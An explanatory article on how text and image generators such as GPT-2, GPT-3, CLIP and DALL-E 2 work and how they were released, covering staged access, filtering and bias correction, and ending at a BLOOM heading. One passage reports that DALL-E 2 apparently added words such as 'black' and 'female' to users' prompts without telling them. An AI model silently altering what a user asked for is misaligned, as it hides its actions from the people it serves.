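# DALL-E 2, Midjourney, GPT-3.5 and BLOOM: how text and image generators reached the public, and what followed

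## Before 2022: how the generators work and who could use them

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, pictures or sound after training on a large number of existing examples. In 2022 several such programs, previously limited to a few laboratories, became available to anyone with a browser or a graphics card. DALL-E 2 (from the San Francisco company OpenAI), Midjourney and Stable Diffusion turn a typed description, called a prompt, into a picture. GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind ChatGPT, writes text, as does BLOOM, which was built by a research community of more than a thousand people. The basic techniques and most of the arguments about who should have access to them already existed by the end of 2021.

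### Text, one token at a time

A language model is a program trained to predict the next piece of a text. The piece is a token, usually a word or part of a word, from a fixed vocabulary that typically runs to tens of thousands of entries. To write, the program predicts over and over. If x is a whole text, x_t its token at position t and x_<t everything before that position, then the model's probability for the text is a product over all positions:

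p(x) = ∏ p(x_t | x_<t)

This is the ordinary chain rule of probability and holds for any sequence whatever. The model's contribution is an estimate of each factor.

Suppose the prompt is "The ferry leaves at". The model returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next token. With invented numbers, "noon" might get 0.20, "six" 0.15 and "purple" almost zero. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, say "six", adds it to the text and runs the model again on "The ferry leaves at six". Repeating the process, it draws "every" (0.10), "morning" (0.60) and a full stop (0.80). The probability of the whole continuation is 0.15 × 0.10 × 0.60 × 0.80, or 0.0072. Because the draws are random, the same prompt can produce a different sentence next time. The process doesn't include checking a timetable, so the sentence can be fluent even if the ferry actually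 leaves at seven.

Most language models since about 2018 have computed these probabilities with a transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic with adjustable numbers called parameters, which training changes little by little until the predictions improve. The transformer first turns each token into a list of numbers. Then, in each layer, an operation called attention compares each position with the positions before it, converts the comparisons into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to mix information from the earlier positions into the current one. In the ferry sentence, the position of "at" might take in a lot of information from "ferry" and "leaves", which makes a time of day more likely than a street address. A mask hides later tokens, because the training task would otherwise be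 trivial. The design lets a word depend directly on another word hundreds of tokens back. It also lets the computer work on all positions of a text at once during training, which suits graphics processors.

The first stage of training, called pretraining, needs no human labels, because the text itself supplies the correct next token. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes GPT-2, a transformer with 1.5 billion parameters, trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. To get pages of tolerable quality, OpenAI used only those linked in posts on the forum Reddit with a score of at least three. On LAMBADA, a test in which the last word of a passage depends on the wider context, GPT-2 reached a perplexity of 8.6, compared with a previous record of 99 and roughly 1 to 2 for people. Perplexity is, loosely, the number of equally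 likely words that would leave the same uncertainty. The quality of GPT-2's samples was uneven. OpenAI got a reasonable text about half the time on familiar subjects such as Brexit, did worse on technical ones, and noted that the model sometimes described fires burning under water.

A model of this kind only continues text, so the user has to write a prompt that the answer would naturally continue. GPT-3, which succeeded GPT-2 in 2020, would translate an English sentence into French if the user followed the sentence with "French translation:". Including a few worked examples in the prompt often helped. Later models answer plain requests because their developers trained them further to give answers that people prefer.

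### Pictures from tokens and pictures from noise

Shirvani (2026) explains in a technical survey, *Image Generation Models*, that the product formula also works for pictures, with pixels in place of words. But a small colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 numbers, and a program that produces them one after another is slow.

The first DALL-E, which OpenAI announced in January 2021, used the same formula with a shorter sequence. Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation*, first trained a compressor that turns each picture into a 32 by 32 grid of image tokens, each chosen from 8,192 codes. This 192-fold reduction leaves 1,024 tokens but loses some detail in fur, lettering and thin lines. They then joined up to 256 text tokens from each picture's caption to its 1,024 image tokens and trained a 12-billion-parameter transformer on 250 million such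 pairs from the internet. Given a new caption, the transformer continues it with image tokens, and the second half of the compressor turns these into pixels. In a comparison with DF-GAN, an earlier system, human judges voted DALL-E's picture more realistic in 90.0% of cases and a better match to the caption in 93.3%. A program had selected each DALL-E picture as the best of 512 attempts.

DALL·E struggled with scenes containing several objects. OpenAI's *DALL·E* (2021) gives the example of a hedgehog in a red hat, yellow gloves, blue shirt and green pants. The more items a caption listed, the more often the model put colours on the wrong garment. It could also fail to produce any correct picture when a caption was reworded without changing its meaning.

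DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion work differently. They are diffusion models, image generators trained to remove noise. For each training step the developer's program takes a real picture x_0, picks a noise level t at random and blends the picture with random numbers ε:

x_t = √a_t · x_0 + √(1 − a_t) · ε

The quantity a_t runs from nearly 1, an almost clean picture, down to nearly 0, almost pure static. The network receives the noisy picture x_t, the level t and the caption, and estimates the noise ε. Training reduces the squared difference between this estimate and the noise the program added. If a pixel has the value 0.8, a_t is 0.25 and the noise value is −0.4, the blend is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.866 × (−0.4), about 0.05. Anyone who knows the noise can reverse the calculation and recover 0.8, so a good estimate of the noise also gives a good estimate of the picture.

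To make a new picture, the program starts from pure static, with no original picture underneath. The network estimates the noise, the program removes part of it, and the cycle repeats, from tens of times to as many as a thousand. It takes many steps because the network's best estimate from heavy static is a blurred average of all the pictures that might fit the prompt. The result settles on one of them only through small corrections, each based on a fresh estimate. The broad composition emerges early and the texture late. Different starting static gives a different picture for the same prompt.

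Left to itself, this procedure often follows the caption only loosely. Guidance is the usual remedy: a sampling method that pushes an image closer to its prompt at some cost in variety. In its common form the developer blanks out the caption in a fraction of the training examples, so that one network learns to estimate noise both with and without a caption. At each step of sampling the program computes both estimates and exaggerates the difference:

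ε_guided = ε_without + w · (ε_with − ε_without)

With w = 1, this is just the estimate with the caption. If the estimates for some pixel are 0.30 without the caption and 0.20 with it, then w = 3 gives 0.30 − 3 × 0.10 = 0, well below both. Higher values of w make the picture match the caption more closely and make the pictures for one prompt more alike. Very high values tend to produce garish colours. DALL-E 2 adds a separate stage between caption and picture, and Stable Diffusion removes noise from a compressed version of the picture, but both use this loop.

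### How CLIP scores a picture against a caption

CLIP, a program OpenAI published in early 2021, chose DALL-E's best attempt out of 512. It measures how well a picture and a caption match, but it cannot draw pictures. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 400 million pairs of pictures and text from the internet, collecting up to 20,000 pairs for each of 500,000 search queries (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021).

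CLIP consists of two networks. One turns a picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for it, and the other does the same for a text, with lists of equal length so that the two are comparable. The score is the cosine of the angle between the lists I and T:

s = (I · T) / (|I| |T|)

It is 1 when the lists point the same way and falls as they diverge. Training works on batches. With photographs of a dog, a bridge and a cake and their three captions there are nine possible pairings, three right and six wrong, and training raises the scores of the right ones and lowers the rest. More exactly, for picture i the scores against all captions in the batch become probabilities,

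p(caption j | picture i) = exp(s_ij / τ) / Σ_k exp(s_ik / τ)

where τ is a learned number that sets how sharply the probabilities separate. The loss penalises a low probability for the true caption, and a mirror-image term does the same for each caption against all pictures. The real batches contained 32,768 pairs, and so more than a billion wrong pairings each.

Radford and colleagues first tried to train a network to write out each picture's caption. Web captions vary so much that training it to pick the right caption for each picture took far less training for the same accuracy. The resulting network, CLIP, could also sort pictures into categories it hadn't been trained to recognise. The user writes out the names of the candidate categories and picks the one with the highest score. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, CLIP matched the accuracy of a well-known earlier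 network without using any of the 1.28 million labelled examples that network had needed. But CLIP's score measures resemblance to the way people caption pictures online, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the hedgehog's gloves are yellow.

### GPT-2 and the case for holding a model back

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019, it withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It said it feared people would use the model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text on a large scale, including misleading news articles, impersonation, fake social media posts, spam and phishing. Researchers got a version with 124 million parameters (OpenAI first gave the figure as 117 million), about 8% of the full size. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and wrote that it was not sure the decision was right.

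OpenAI adopted the phrase "staged release" for GPT-2 in an update in May 2019. It means opening a system to more people step by step, with checks between the steps. MIT Technology Review described the update as a revision of OpenAI's stance. The company released the 355-million-parameter version that month, the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's own account with outside partners, presents all nine months as one plan, although in February OpenAI had promised only a smaller model and further public discussion in six months.

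Many academics in the field thought GPT-2 was nothing special and OpenAI's decision to withhold it was a bid for publicity, according to Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*. Jeremy Howard, a founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, disagreed about the model and was undecided about the motive. He estimated that making a copy would take 80 rented graphics processors a month and cost about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. He concluded that withholding the model would give people at least a couple of months to prepare, much as a computer security researcher warns the maker of a program before publishing a flaw. But it would not stop a foreign government with $100,000 to spend on an election, and it would keep the tool from people who might build defences against one.

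Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher, argued for releasing GPT-2 in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). He distinguished destructive technologies, such as engineered viruses, which he said society has to lock up, from deceptive ones, which lose most of their force once people know what they can do. He used Photoshop as an example, arguing that Stalin's retouched photographs worked on a public that did not know photographs could be faked, whereas everyone now knows they can. He also thought GPT-2's text was too incoherent for direct misuse, citing a showcase sample in which unicorns had four horns, and he feared that other laboratories would copy the secrecy.

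Eric Zelikman, then a Stanford student, replied in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* (2019) that the comparison with Photoshop does not hold for text, because people inform one another mainly in words and use pictures mostly as support. He worried more about faked agreement than about any single false article. During the American dispute over net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike, bulk comments were recognizable because their wording was nearly identical, but a language model could word each one differently. If the public then grew suspicious of all text, it would have to give up something, such as anonymity or open forums full of strangers.

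The two pieces differed less than their titles suggest. Zhang would have accepted a short delay with a fixed end date, and Zelikman expected someone to copy the model within a few months whatever OpenAI did. Zelikman was right about the copy. In August 2019, two students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, ended about six months of secrecy by publishing a comparable model, partly to show that it could be done. Connor Leahy at the Technical University of Munich planned to publish another but decided against it.

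Before the final release of GPT-2, OpenAI's partners at Cornell University had people rate the credibility of the model's texts out of ten. The version with 355 million parameters scored 6.07, the next size up 6.72 and the largest 6.91. OpenAI cited the small gain between the last two as a reason to release the full model, but it equally suggests that most of the persuasive power was already public by August. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute, also a partner, fine-tuned GPT-2 (trained it further on a smaller set of examples) and got it to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's texts, a rate the company judged too low for the detector to be used on its own.

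Solaiman and colleagues found no strong evidence that GPT-2 had been misused. They monitored forums where people organise disinformation and abuse, and found discussion of misuse, mostly by people with little technical skill, but no working code. They acknowledged that this method would miss criminals and states that keep their work private. GPT-2 also often contradicted itself, so nine months without strong evidence of misuse by amateurs in 2019 is a weak guide to how people would use better models.

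*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) suggested that a neutral board choose which outsiders get early access when a model is released in stages. If the developer chooses, an auditor who publishes unflattering results may fear being left out next time.

### GPT-3 by application, DALL-E not at all

OpenAI did not repeat the experiment with GPT-3. In June 2020 it opened an API, an interface through which other people's programs send text to a model on OpenAI's computers and get text back, but it did not release the model itself. Access began as a private test, and by September OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications (OpenAI, 2020). That month it also licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products.

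At the launch, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for offering an API instead of openly releasing its models. Sales would pay for research, few others could have used such large and expensive models anyway, and OpenAI could cut off a customer's access to a model it hosted but could not recall one that had been downloaded. Developers had to pass a review before their product went live. The review covered the product's end users and how open-ended it was, since a tool that writes unlimited text on any subject is the easiest to abuse.

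The third reason addresses the problem that GPT-2 had posed, but it favoured the same outcome as the first, so the outcome doesn't show which weighed more. Some evidence for the safety argument came later, when OpenAI (2024) told the US government that it and Microsoft had found state-backed hackers using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 and had disrupted their operations. It could not have done this if the models had been running on the hackers' own machines. The point is fair, though OpenAI had an interest in making it. A year later, Fortune (2025) reported an admission that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" over open-sourcing.

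The public could not use the first DALL-E to make pictures from text. OpenAI's page of January 5, 2021 let visitors browse pictures for captions the company had prepared, but they could not type their own. The code OpenAI published under the name *DALL-E* includes the picture compressor but not the transformer that makes pictures from text, so outsiders could use it only to compress a photograph into 1,024 tokens and reconstruct it.

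### What hobbyists built on CLIP

OpenAI did release CLIP's code and its weights, the trained parameters. CLIP could not generate images, but it could guide a program that did by scoring how well each picture matched a prompt. The method requires an existing image generator that turns a list of numbers into a picture and was trained without captions. The program starts from a random list, generates a picture and has CLIP score it. It then calculates which small changes to the list would raise the score, makes them, and repeats the process hundreds of times. Neither network needs any new training.

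Ryan Murdock, an artist and programmer, did this in early 2021 with a generator called BigGAN and named the result Big Sleep. Others packaged it so that anyone with a suitable graphics card could type a line such as "a lonely house in the woods" and wait for a picture. A better-known version used the generator VQGAN. It is unclear who thought of it first. The supplement to *VQGAN-CLIP* (Crowson, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) credits the idea to Katherine Crowson, while *Ryan Murdock (Advadnoun)*, a profile from the artists' residency Stochastic Labs, credits Murdock. Crowson and Murdock both shared working code before the public could use DALL-E. *VQGAN-CLIP*, which describes the method formally, stresses that it made good pictures from complicated prompts without the expensive special training that earlier systems had needed.

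A small art scene grew up around these tools. *Alien Dreams*, a chronicle of the scene by the student group ML Berkeley, calls CLIP a "natural language steering wheel" and shows images made from prompts such as "a cityscape at night", which produced recognisable city lights in an abstract, dreamlike arrangement. The public first got hands-on access to these tools from an outsider who had downloaded a model. The same had happened with text in 2019, when Adam King put the released GPT-2 models behind a web page called TalktoTransformer.com, a launch OpenAI recorded in its six-month review.

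### Six levels of access

By this time, "released" could mean many things. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorted the possibilities into six levels. Irene Solaiman had been first author on OpenAI's GPT-2 report and now worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for download.

| Level | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | See only what the developer chooses to show | First DALL-E |
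| Gradual or staged | Get the system in steps over a set period | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Type prompts into the developer's website or app | Midjourney |
| Cloud-based or API | Send requests from their own programs, sometimes fine-tune | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | Run and alter the model on their own machines, without all its components | CLIP |
| Fully open | Download everything, training data included | GPT-J |

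Solaiman places GPT-2 and GPT-3 by how their developer first released them, so GPT-2 stays at the second level although anyone can now download it. The first DALL-E belongs at the closed end because the definition allows a public announcement, though OpenAI's publication of the compressor is a small exception. CLIP counts as downloadable rather than fully open because OpenAI did not release the 400 million training pairs. EleutherAI, a volunteer collective, released the language model GPT-J and also published the text used to train it.

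A developer can choose whether to vet users of a website, an API or a download. GPT-3's API, for example, initially required an application. Vetting is least effective for downloads, since one approved user can pass the file to another.

The more open a system is, the easier it is for outsiders to study and the harder it is for anyone to control. Closed systems leave power with the few companies rich enough to build them. In Solaiman's survey of releases from 2018 to 2022, most language models with fewer than six billion parameters were relatively open. Larger models, especially those from big companies, tended to stay closed, and restrictions became more common after GPT-2.

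## April to November 2022: DALL-E 2 and its gradual release

OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 in April 2022. At first only about 200 people outside the company could use it, but they could type their own prompts, which the first DALL-E had never allowed outsiders to do. By November anyone could sign up, and other companies could build the generator into their own products.

### From caption to picture

*Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022) describes DALL-E 2 as a chain of networks. Given a caption, such as the paper's sample prompt "a teddy bear on a skateboard in times square", CLIP's text network first turns it into an embedding. Countless pictures fit this caption, with the bear facing left or right, at noon or at night, and each would have its own CLIP embedding. A second network, the prior, therefore produces an embedding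 that one fitting picture might have. The prior is a diffusion model, but it works on a list of 1,024 numbers instead of pixels, with the caption and the text embedding as input. The program runs the prior twice and keeps the result that better matches the text embedding.

The decoder, also a diffusion model, then turns the image embedding into a picture of 64 by 64 pixels, about the size of a desktop icon. Two more diffusion models enlarge it without receiving the caption, since they only have to add plausible fine detail. OpenAI trained these two models on slightly degraded small pictures so that they could handle flaws in the decoder's output.

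| Stage | Output | Parameters | Denoising steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | Image embedding | 1 billion | 64 |
| Decoder | 64 × 64 pixels | 3.5 billion | 250 |
| First enlargement | 256 × 256 pixels | 700 million | 27 |
| Second enlargement | 1,024 × 1,024 pixels | 300 million | 15 |

Together these four networks have about 5.5 billion parameters, not counting CLIP, which is less than half of the first DALL-E's 12 billion.

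In symbols, with x for the picture, y for the caption and z for the picture's CLIP embedding:

P(x|y) = P(x|z, y) · P(z|y)

A formula like this would normally need a sum over every possible z, but one term is enough here because each picture has exactly one CLIP embedding. To generate a picture, the program first draws z from P(z|y) with the prior, then draws x from P(x|z, y) with the decoder and the two enlargers.

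### Variations, blends and edits by text

The decoder can also start from the embedding of an existing picture. CLIP's image network computes the embedding, so the prior isn't needed, and the decoder generates new versions from fresh noise. The versions share whatever the embedding captures and differ in the rest. When Ramesh and colleagues used a surrealist painting that contained a clock, the new versions kept the clock and the surrealist style but changed lesser details.

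To copy the original closely, the program also needs the specific noise that the decoder would turn into that picture. It finds this noise by running the denoising process backwards. A setting called η controls how much new randomness enters at each decoding step. At zero, the decoder reproduces the picture, and higher values produce images less like it.

Blending two pictures means moving from one embedding, z₁, to the other, z₂. The program rotates between them:

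z_θ = [sin((1 − θ)Ω) · z₁ + sin(θΩ) · z₂] / sin Ω

Ω is the angle between the two lists, and θ runs from 0 (the first picture) to 1 (the second). If the lists have length 1 and are at right angles, the halfway point combines 0.71 of each and also has length 1. A plain average would combine 0.5 of each and be shorter than the embedding of any real picture.

Editing a picture with text uses the same rotation. To turn a winter landscape into an autumn one, the program subtracts the embedding of "a photo of a landscape in winter" from that of "a photo of a landscape in fall" and rescales the difference to length 1. It then rotates the picture's embedding towards this difference, typically with θ of 0.25 to 0.5, and decodes the result. This works because CLIP embeds captions and pictures in the same space, so the difference between two captions roughly matches the difference between the pictures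 they describe.

The Edit tool that the public later received instead redrew part of a picture to fit a new description, a technique called inpainting. In August OpenAI added outpainting, which extends a picture beyond its original borders, taking account of its existing shadows and textures.

Decoding an embedding also helps researchers find out what CLIP records. A known way to fool CLIP is to put a false written label on an object. Given a photograph of a Granny Smith apple labelled "iPod", CLIP assigned a probability of 99.98% to "iPod" and 0.02% to the apple. Yet when Ramesh and colleagues decoded the photograph's embedding, they got apples and never an iPod, so the embedding evidently still held information about the apple.

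### What the tests found

In 2022 researchers usually tested such generators on MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. They generated pictures from its captions and computed the FID, a score of how far a set of generated images differs statistically from real ones. Lower is better. An image-recognition network turns every picture into a list of numbers, and the score compares the averages μ and the spreads Σ of the real (r) and generated (g) lists:

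FID = |μ_r − μ_g|² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. If a single number described each picture, the formula would reduce to the squared difference of the averages plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. If real pictures had an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and generated ones had an average of 6 and a standard deviation of 1, the score would be 1 + 1 = 2. Half of that score comes from the generated pictures varying less than the real ones, so a generator that keeps making the same excellent picture does badly.

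DALL-E 2 achieved a Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) of 10.39 on the MS-COCO image-caption dataset, where a lower score is better. The first DALL-E had scored about 28, and OpenAI's GLIDE, from December 2021, had scored 12.24. GLIDE is a diffusion model that works from the caption without a CLIP image embedding. None of these three models had trained on MS-COCO. Make-A-Scene, which had trained on it, scored 7.55.

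Ramesh and colleagues also used FID to test whether the prior helped. With small models, they got 7.99 using a prior, 9.16 using a decoder trained on text embeddings, and 16.55 when they fed text embeddings to a decoder trained on image embeddings. People preferred the version with the prior to the decoder trained on text embeddings in 57.0% of comparisons for realism. For match to the caption, they preferred it in 53.1%, with a margin of error of 3.1 points, which is barely distinguishable from chance.

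DALL-E 2 did less well against GLIDE in human evaluations than on FID scores. Judges preferred its images in 48.9% of comparisons for realism, a tie within the margin of error, and in 45.3% for match to the caption, where GLIDE was somewhat better. DALL-E 2 won clearly only on variety, with 70.5%. For that test, the judges saw two grids of sixteen pictures each, made from the same caption, and chose the more diverse one.

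DALL-E 2's pictures stay varied under stronger guidance because the prior fixes the scene before guidance acts on the decoder. For the prompt "a green vase filled with red roses", stronger guidance made GLIDE's vases much the same size and colour, seen from the same angle. DALL-E 2's vases stayed different, while their lighting and shadows improved. When Ramesh and colleagues weakened GLIDE's guidance, it came very close to DALL-E 2 in realism and match to the caption, but its pictures were still less varied.

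Evaluators also compared DALL-E 2 with the first DALL-E and preferred the new system in 88.8% of cases for realism and 71.7% for match to the caption, according to OpenAI's product page, *DALL·E 2*. Since GLIDE was just as realistic, most of that improvement probably came from the switch to diffusion, which OpenAI had made before it added the prior. All these figures are OpenAI's own. The figures in the paper also describe a research version, while the public used a model of similar size that OpenAI had trained for longer, on more pictures that it had filtered more carefully.

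### Red cubes and misspelled signs

When asked for "a red cube on top of a blue cube", DALL-E 2 often put the colours on the wrong cubes, more often than GLIDE did. Ramesh and colleagues suspected the CLIP embedding, which does not explicitly tie a property to an object. To check, they computed embeddings of pictures with several objects and decoded them back into pictures. The new pictures had swapped colours and unreliable relative sizes. The test did not use the prior, so the information must have been lost in the embedding or in the decoder's use of it.

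CLIP's training may explain this problem. A training batch seldom contains two captions that differ only in which cube is red, so CLIP could nearly always pick the right caption by recording "red", "blue" and "cube", without recording which cube was which color. OpenAI also gave the decoder the caption itself, partly hoping to fix this, but found that it helped little.

DALL-E 2 also struggled with lettering, for a related reason. The prompt "A sign that says deep learning" produced signs with garbled words. The CLIP embedding may not record spelling precisely, and the system receives the caption as tokens, which don't show their individual letters. For the model to write a word correctly, each of the word's tokens would have to appear written out in its training images.

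Crowded scenes such as Times Square lacked detail, probably because the decoder has only 4,096 pixels for the whole scene. *What DALL-E 2 can and cannot do*, an early user's collection of tests, also found better results for single objects and close-ups than for larger scenes. The user found the results stunning for subjects common in stock photography.

Google researchers soon found further evidence against relying on CLIP. Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, trained versions of their generator, Imagen, with different networks to process the caption, including CLIP's and T5-XXL, a language model with 4.6 billion parameters trained on text alone. These two did about equally well on MS-COCO. The researchers then wrote DrawBench, a set of 200 harder prompts in 11 categories that include colours, counting,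 positions and lettering. Human raters preferred the T5 version in all 11 categories. Some of the advantage may come from T5's size, since language models are generally much larger than CLIP's text network.

### Safeguards and their side effects

In February 2022, before announcing DALL-E 2, OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to look for flaws and ways to abuse it. One of their main suggestions was to open it only to trusted users at first, according to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022). OpenAI followed the advice and limited access to 400 people. It said this would keep the number of pictures small enough for people to review, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Why is OpenAI slow in releasing its innovation to public*. Half were OpenAI employees, 165 were "company friends", such as board members, relatives and some Microsoft staff, and ten were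 creative professionals, which leaves about 25 places for researchers.

OpenAI also asked these early users not to share realistic pictures that included faces. By July it was rejecting uploaded photographs with realistic faces and attempts to depict public figures, and it had added measures against generating realistic pictures of real people's faces. Other filters blocked prompts for violent, sexual or political pictures.

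OpenAI had begun filtering earlier, with the training data, and described the process in a post on its work before training. Its staff labelled a few hundred examples of violent or sexual pictures and trained classifiers on them. They then improved the classifiers by having people label the doubtful cases, and ran them over hundreds of millions of images. They set the threshold to catch nearly all the bad images, even if that meant removing many harmless ones, because adding data later is easier than removing what a model has learned. The filters removed about 5% of the data, most of it harmless.

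To measure the effect of filtering, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data. The filtered copy made fewer explicit pictures, as intended, but also fewer pictures of women. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered copy already favoured men, and the filtered one showed them almost exclusively. A large-scale count of captions confirmed the shift, showing that filtering had cut the frequency of "woman" by 14% and that of "man" by only 6%. OpenAI suspected that the original data showed women more often in sexualised ways, and that the classifiers might have been biased too.

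The remedy was to make some of the surviving pictures count for more in training. OpenAI trained another, deliberately weak classifier to guess whether a picture came from the unfiltered or the filtered collection, and weighted each picture by

w = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

In OpenAI's example, a collection is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes half the cats and three quarters of the dogs, leaving dogs as a third of the remainder. If the classifier can tell only cats from dogs, its estimate for a dog is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.33) = 0.6, so w is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. For a cat, w is 0.75. Each dog therefore counts twice as much as each cat, which restores the balance. The classifier has to be weak because a strong one might learn the filter's exact rule instead of broad categories such as "dog".

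With these weights, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" came within about 1% of their original values, and the pictures again resembled those of the unfiltered model. But the method could only restore the bias of the original data, in which most chief executives were men.

OpenAI also worked on memorisation, a model's ability to closely reproduce parts of its training data. It generated pictures for 50,000 captions from the training set and found a few hundred near-copies of training pictures. Almost all were simple graphics that appeared in the data many times with small changes, such as one clock drawn at one, two and three o'clock. Checking the training data for duplicates by comparing every pair of pictures would have taken hundreds of quadrillions of comparisons, so OpenAI grouped similar pictures and searched only within each group. In a trial on part of the data, repeating this with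 five different groupings found 97% of the duplicate pairs.

Removing the duplicates shrank the collection by almost a quarter, and human evaluators slightly preferred the model trained on the rest. A repeat of the 50,000-caption test found no copies. This is good evidence that copying had become rare, but with a sample of this size, the true rate for such captions could be as high as about one in 17,000.

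In July OpenAI introduced a technique that made the system's pictures of people more diverse when a prompt such as "firefighter" did not specify race or gender. OpenAI said users were then 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds, but it did not give the starting rate, so the figure does not show how common such pictures became. Researchers who experimented with the system noticed that it seemed to add words such as "black" and "female" to prompts without telling the user, according to a summary in the AI Incident Database. If so, the change did not alter the model's own associations.

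### From 200 outsiders to three million users

Early users had made more than three million pictures by May 18, when OpenAI began admitting up to 1,000 people a week from its waiting list. *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) reports that the company's systems flagged fewer than 0.05% of downloaded or publicly shared pictures as possible violations of its rules, and that human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those. Even if users had downloaded or shared every picture, that would mean at most about 1,500 flagged pictures and 450 confirmed violations. But the early users were mostly employees, friends and invited guests who knew the company was watching, so the low rate was weak evidence of how strangers would behave.

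Miles Brundage, then OpenAI's head of policy research, told Vox that the limited release was justified because many problems only appear in real use. Vox's writer was not convinced, since researchers already knew about many of the problems, including biased images, and had no good solutions. Brundage also said that some of OpenAI's researchers had been eager to release DALL-E 2 because others were catching up.

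At 1,000 people a week, OpenAI would have added about 9,000 users in the nine weeks after May 18. The gradual release sped up on July 20, when OpenAI announced that it would invite a million people over the following weeks. It had originally limited access to 400 people so that humans could review most pictures. That was no longer practical, and OpenAI relied on a mixture of automated and human monitoring.

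The July announcement, OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022), also set prices. Each user got 50 free credits in the first month and 15 in every later month, and could buy 115 more for $15. One credit covered either a prompt, which produced four pictures within seconds (Michigan Public, 2022), or an edit or variation, which produced three. With purchased credits, each picture cost 3.3 cents from a prompt and 4.3 cents from an edit or variation. Users also got the right to sell their pictures, including those made during the preview, which had been for non-commercial use only.

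OpenAI dropped the waiting list on September 28 and kept prices the same (SiliconANGLE, 2022). By then, more than 1.5 million people were making over 2 million pictures a day, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022). The timeline now on that page dates several earlier steps a month too early, including the first DALL-E, which it puts in December 2020. An archived copy (OpenAI, 2022) has the correct months.

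OpenAI said better safety systems had made it possible to open up access to DALL-E 2. VentureBeat pointed out that two more accessible rivals had appeared over the summer, Midjourney in July and Stable Diffusion in August. The timing fits both safety improvements and competition as reasons for the decision.

On November 3, developers got access to DALL-E 2 through an API. OpenAI's *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022) reported more than 3 million users, who were creating over 4 million images a day. Microsoft was adding DALL-E 2 to its Bing search engine and to a new design program, and the fashion company CALA was using it to suggest clothing designs.

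Both sets of figures work out at about 1.3 pictures per user per day, or 40 a month. At four pictures a credit, that is ten credits, fewer than the 15 each user got free. The average user therefore didn't need to pay, though some people made hundreds of pictures and others signed up and lost interest.

### Google keeps Imagen closed

Google had a generator, Imagen, that beat DALL-E 2 on most available measures, but did not let the public use it. In May 2022 Saharia and colleagues reported an FID (lower is better) of 7.27 for Imagen, against 10.39 for DALL-E 2. Human raters on DrawBench also preferred Imagen's pictures for both quality and match to the prompt, though Google had written the test. The paper lists the first DALL-E at 17.89, while OpenAI reported about 28, so FID scores from different laboratories are only roughly comparable.

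Imagen, which has no prior, uses T5-XXL to turn the caption into embeddings. A diffusion model makes a 64 by 64 picture from them, and two more models enlarge it to 1,024 by 1,024. Saharia and colleagues found that a larger text network improved the results much more than a larger image network did. They also found that strong guidance produces garish colours because it pushes the estimated pixel values outside their proper range of −1 to 1. Cutting them off at the limit turns both 1.2 and 2.0 into 1, which leaves flat, saturated patches. Imagen instead picks a limit s from the values in the picture at each step, cuts off anything beyond it and divides everything by s. With s = 2, the two values become 0.6 and 1.0, so they remain distinct.

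Raters shown an Imagen picture and an actual photograph picked Imagen's as the more real-looking 39.5% of the time, where 50% would mean they could not tell the difference. The figure rose to 43.9% for pictures without people.

Google released neither Imagen's code nor a public demonstration. Its reasons included the model's weakness at depicting people, possible misuse for harassment and misinformation, and the training data. Google had filtered only part of the data, which consisted of about 860 million captioned pictures. Nearly half came from LAION-400M, a public collection in which an outside audit had found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. In Google's own small-scale checks, Imagen tended to show people with lighter skin and to match professions to Western gender stereotypes.

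OpenAI had found similar biases in DALL-E 2 and released it anyway, first to a few people and with filters. On the *Imagen* web page, Google Research promised to work on a way to balance the value of outside audits against the risks of unrestricted access. In the meantime, outsiders could not check Google's results or look for faults that Google had missed, the way OpenAI's 23 testers had with DALL-E 2.

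On November 2, the day before OpenAI opened its API, Google previewed two demos for its AI Test Kitchen app. 9to5Google's *AI Test Kitchen adding text-to-image demos* (2022) reported that users could design a city in City Dreamer and a monster in Wobble. Both demos ran on a limited form of Imagen, according to Gizmodo.

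## July 2022: BLOOM, a language model anyone could download

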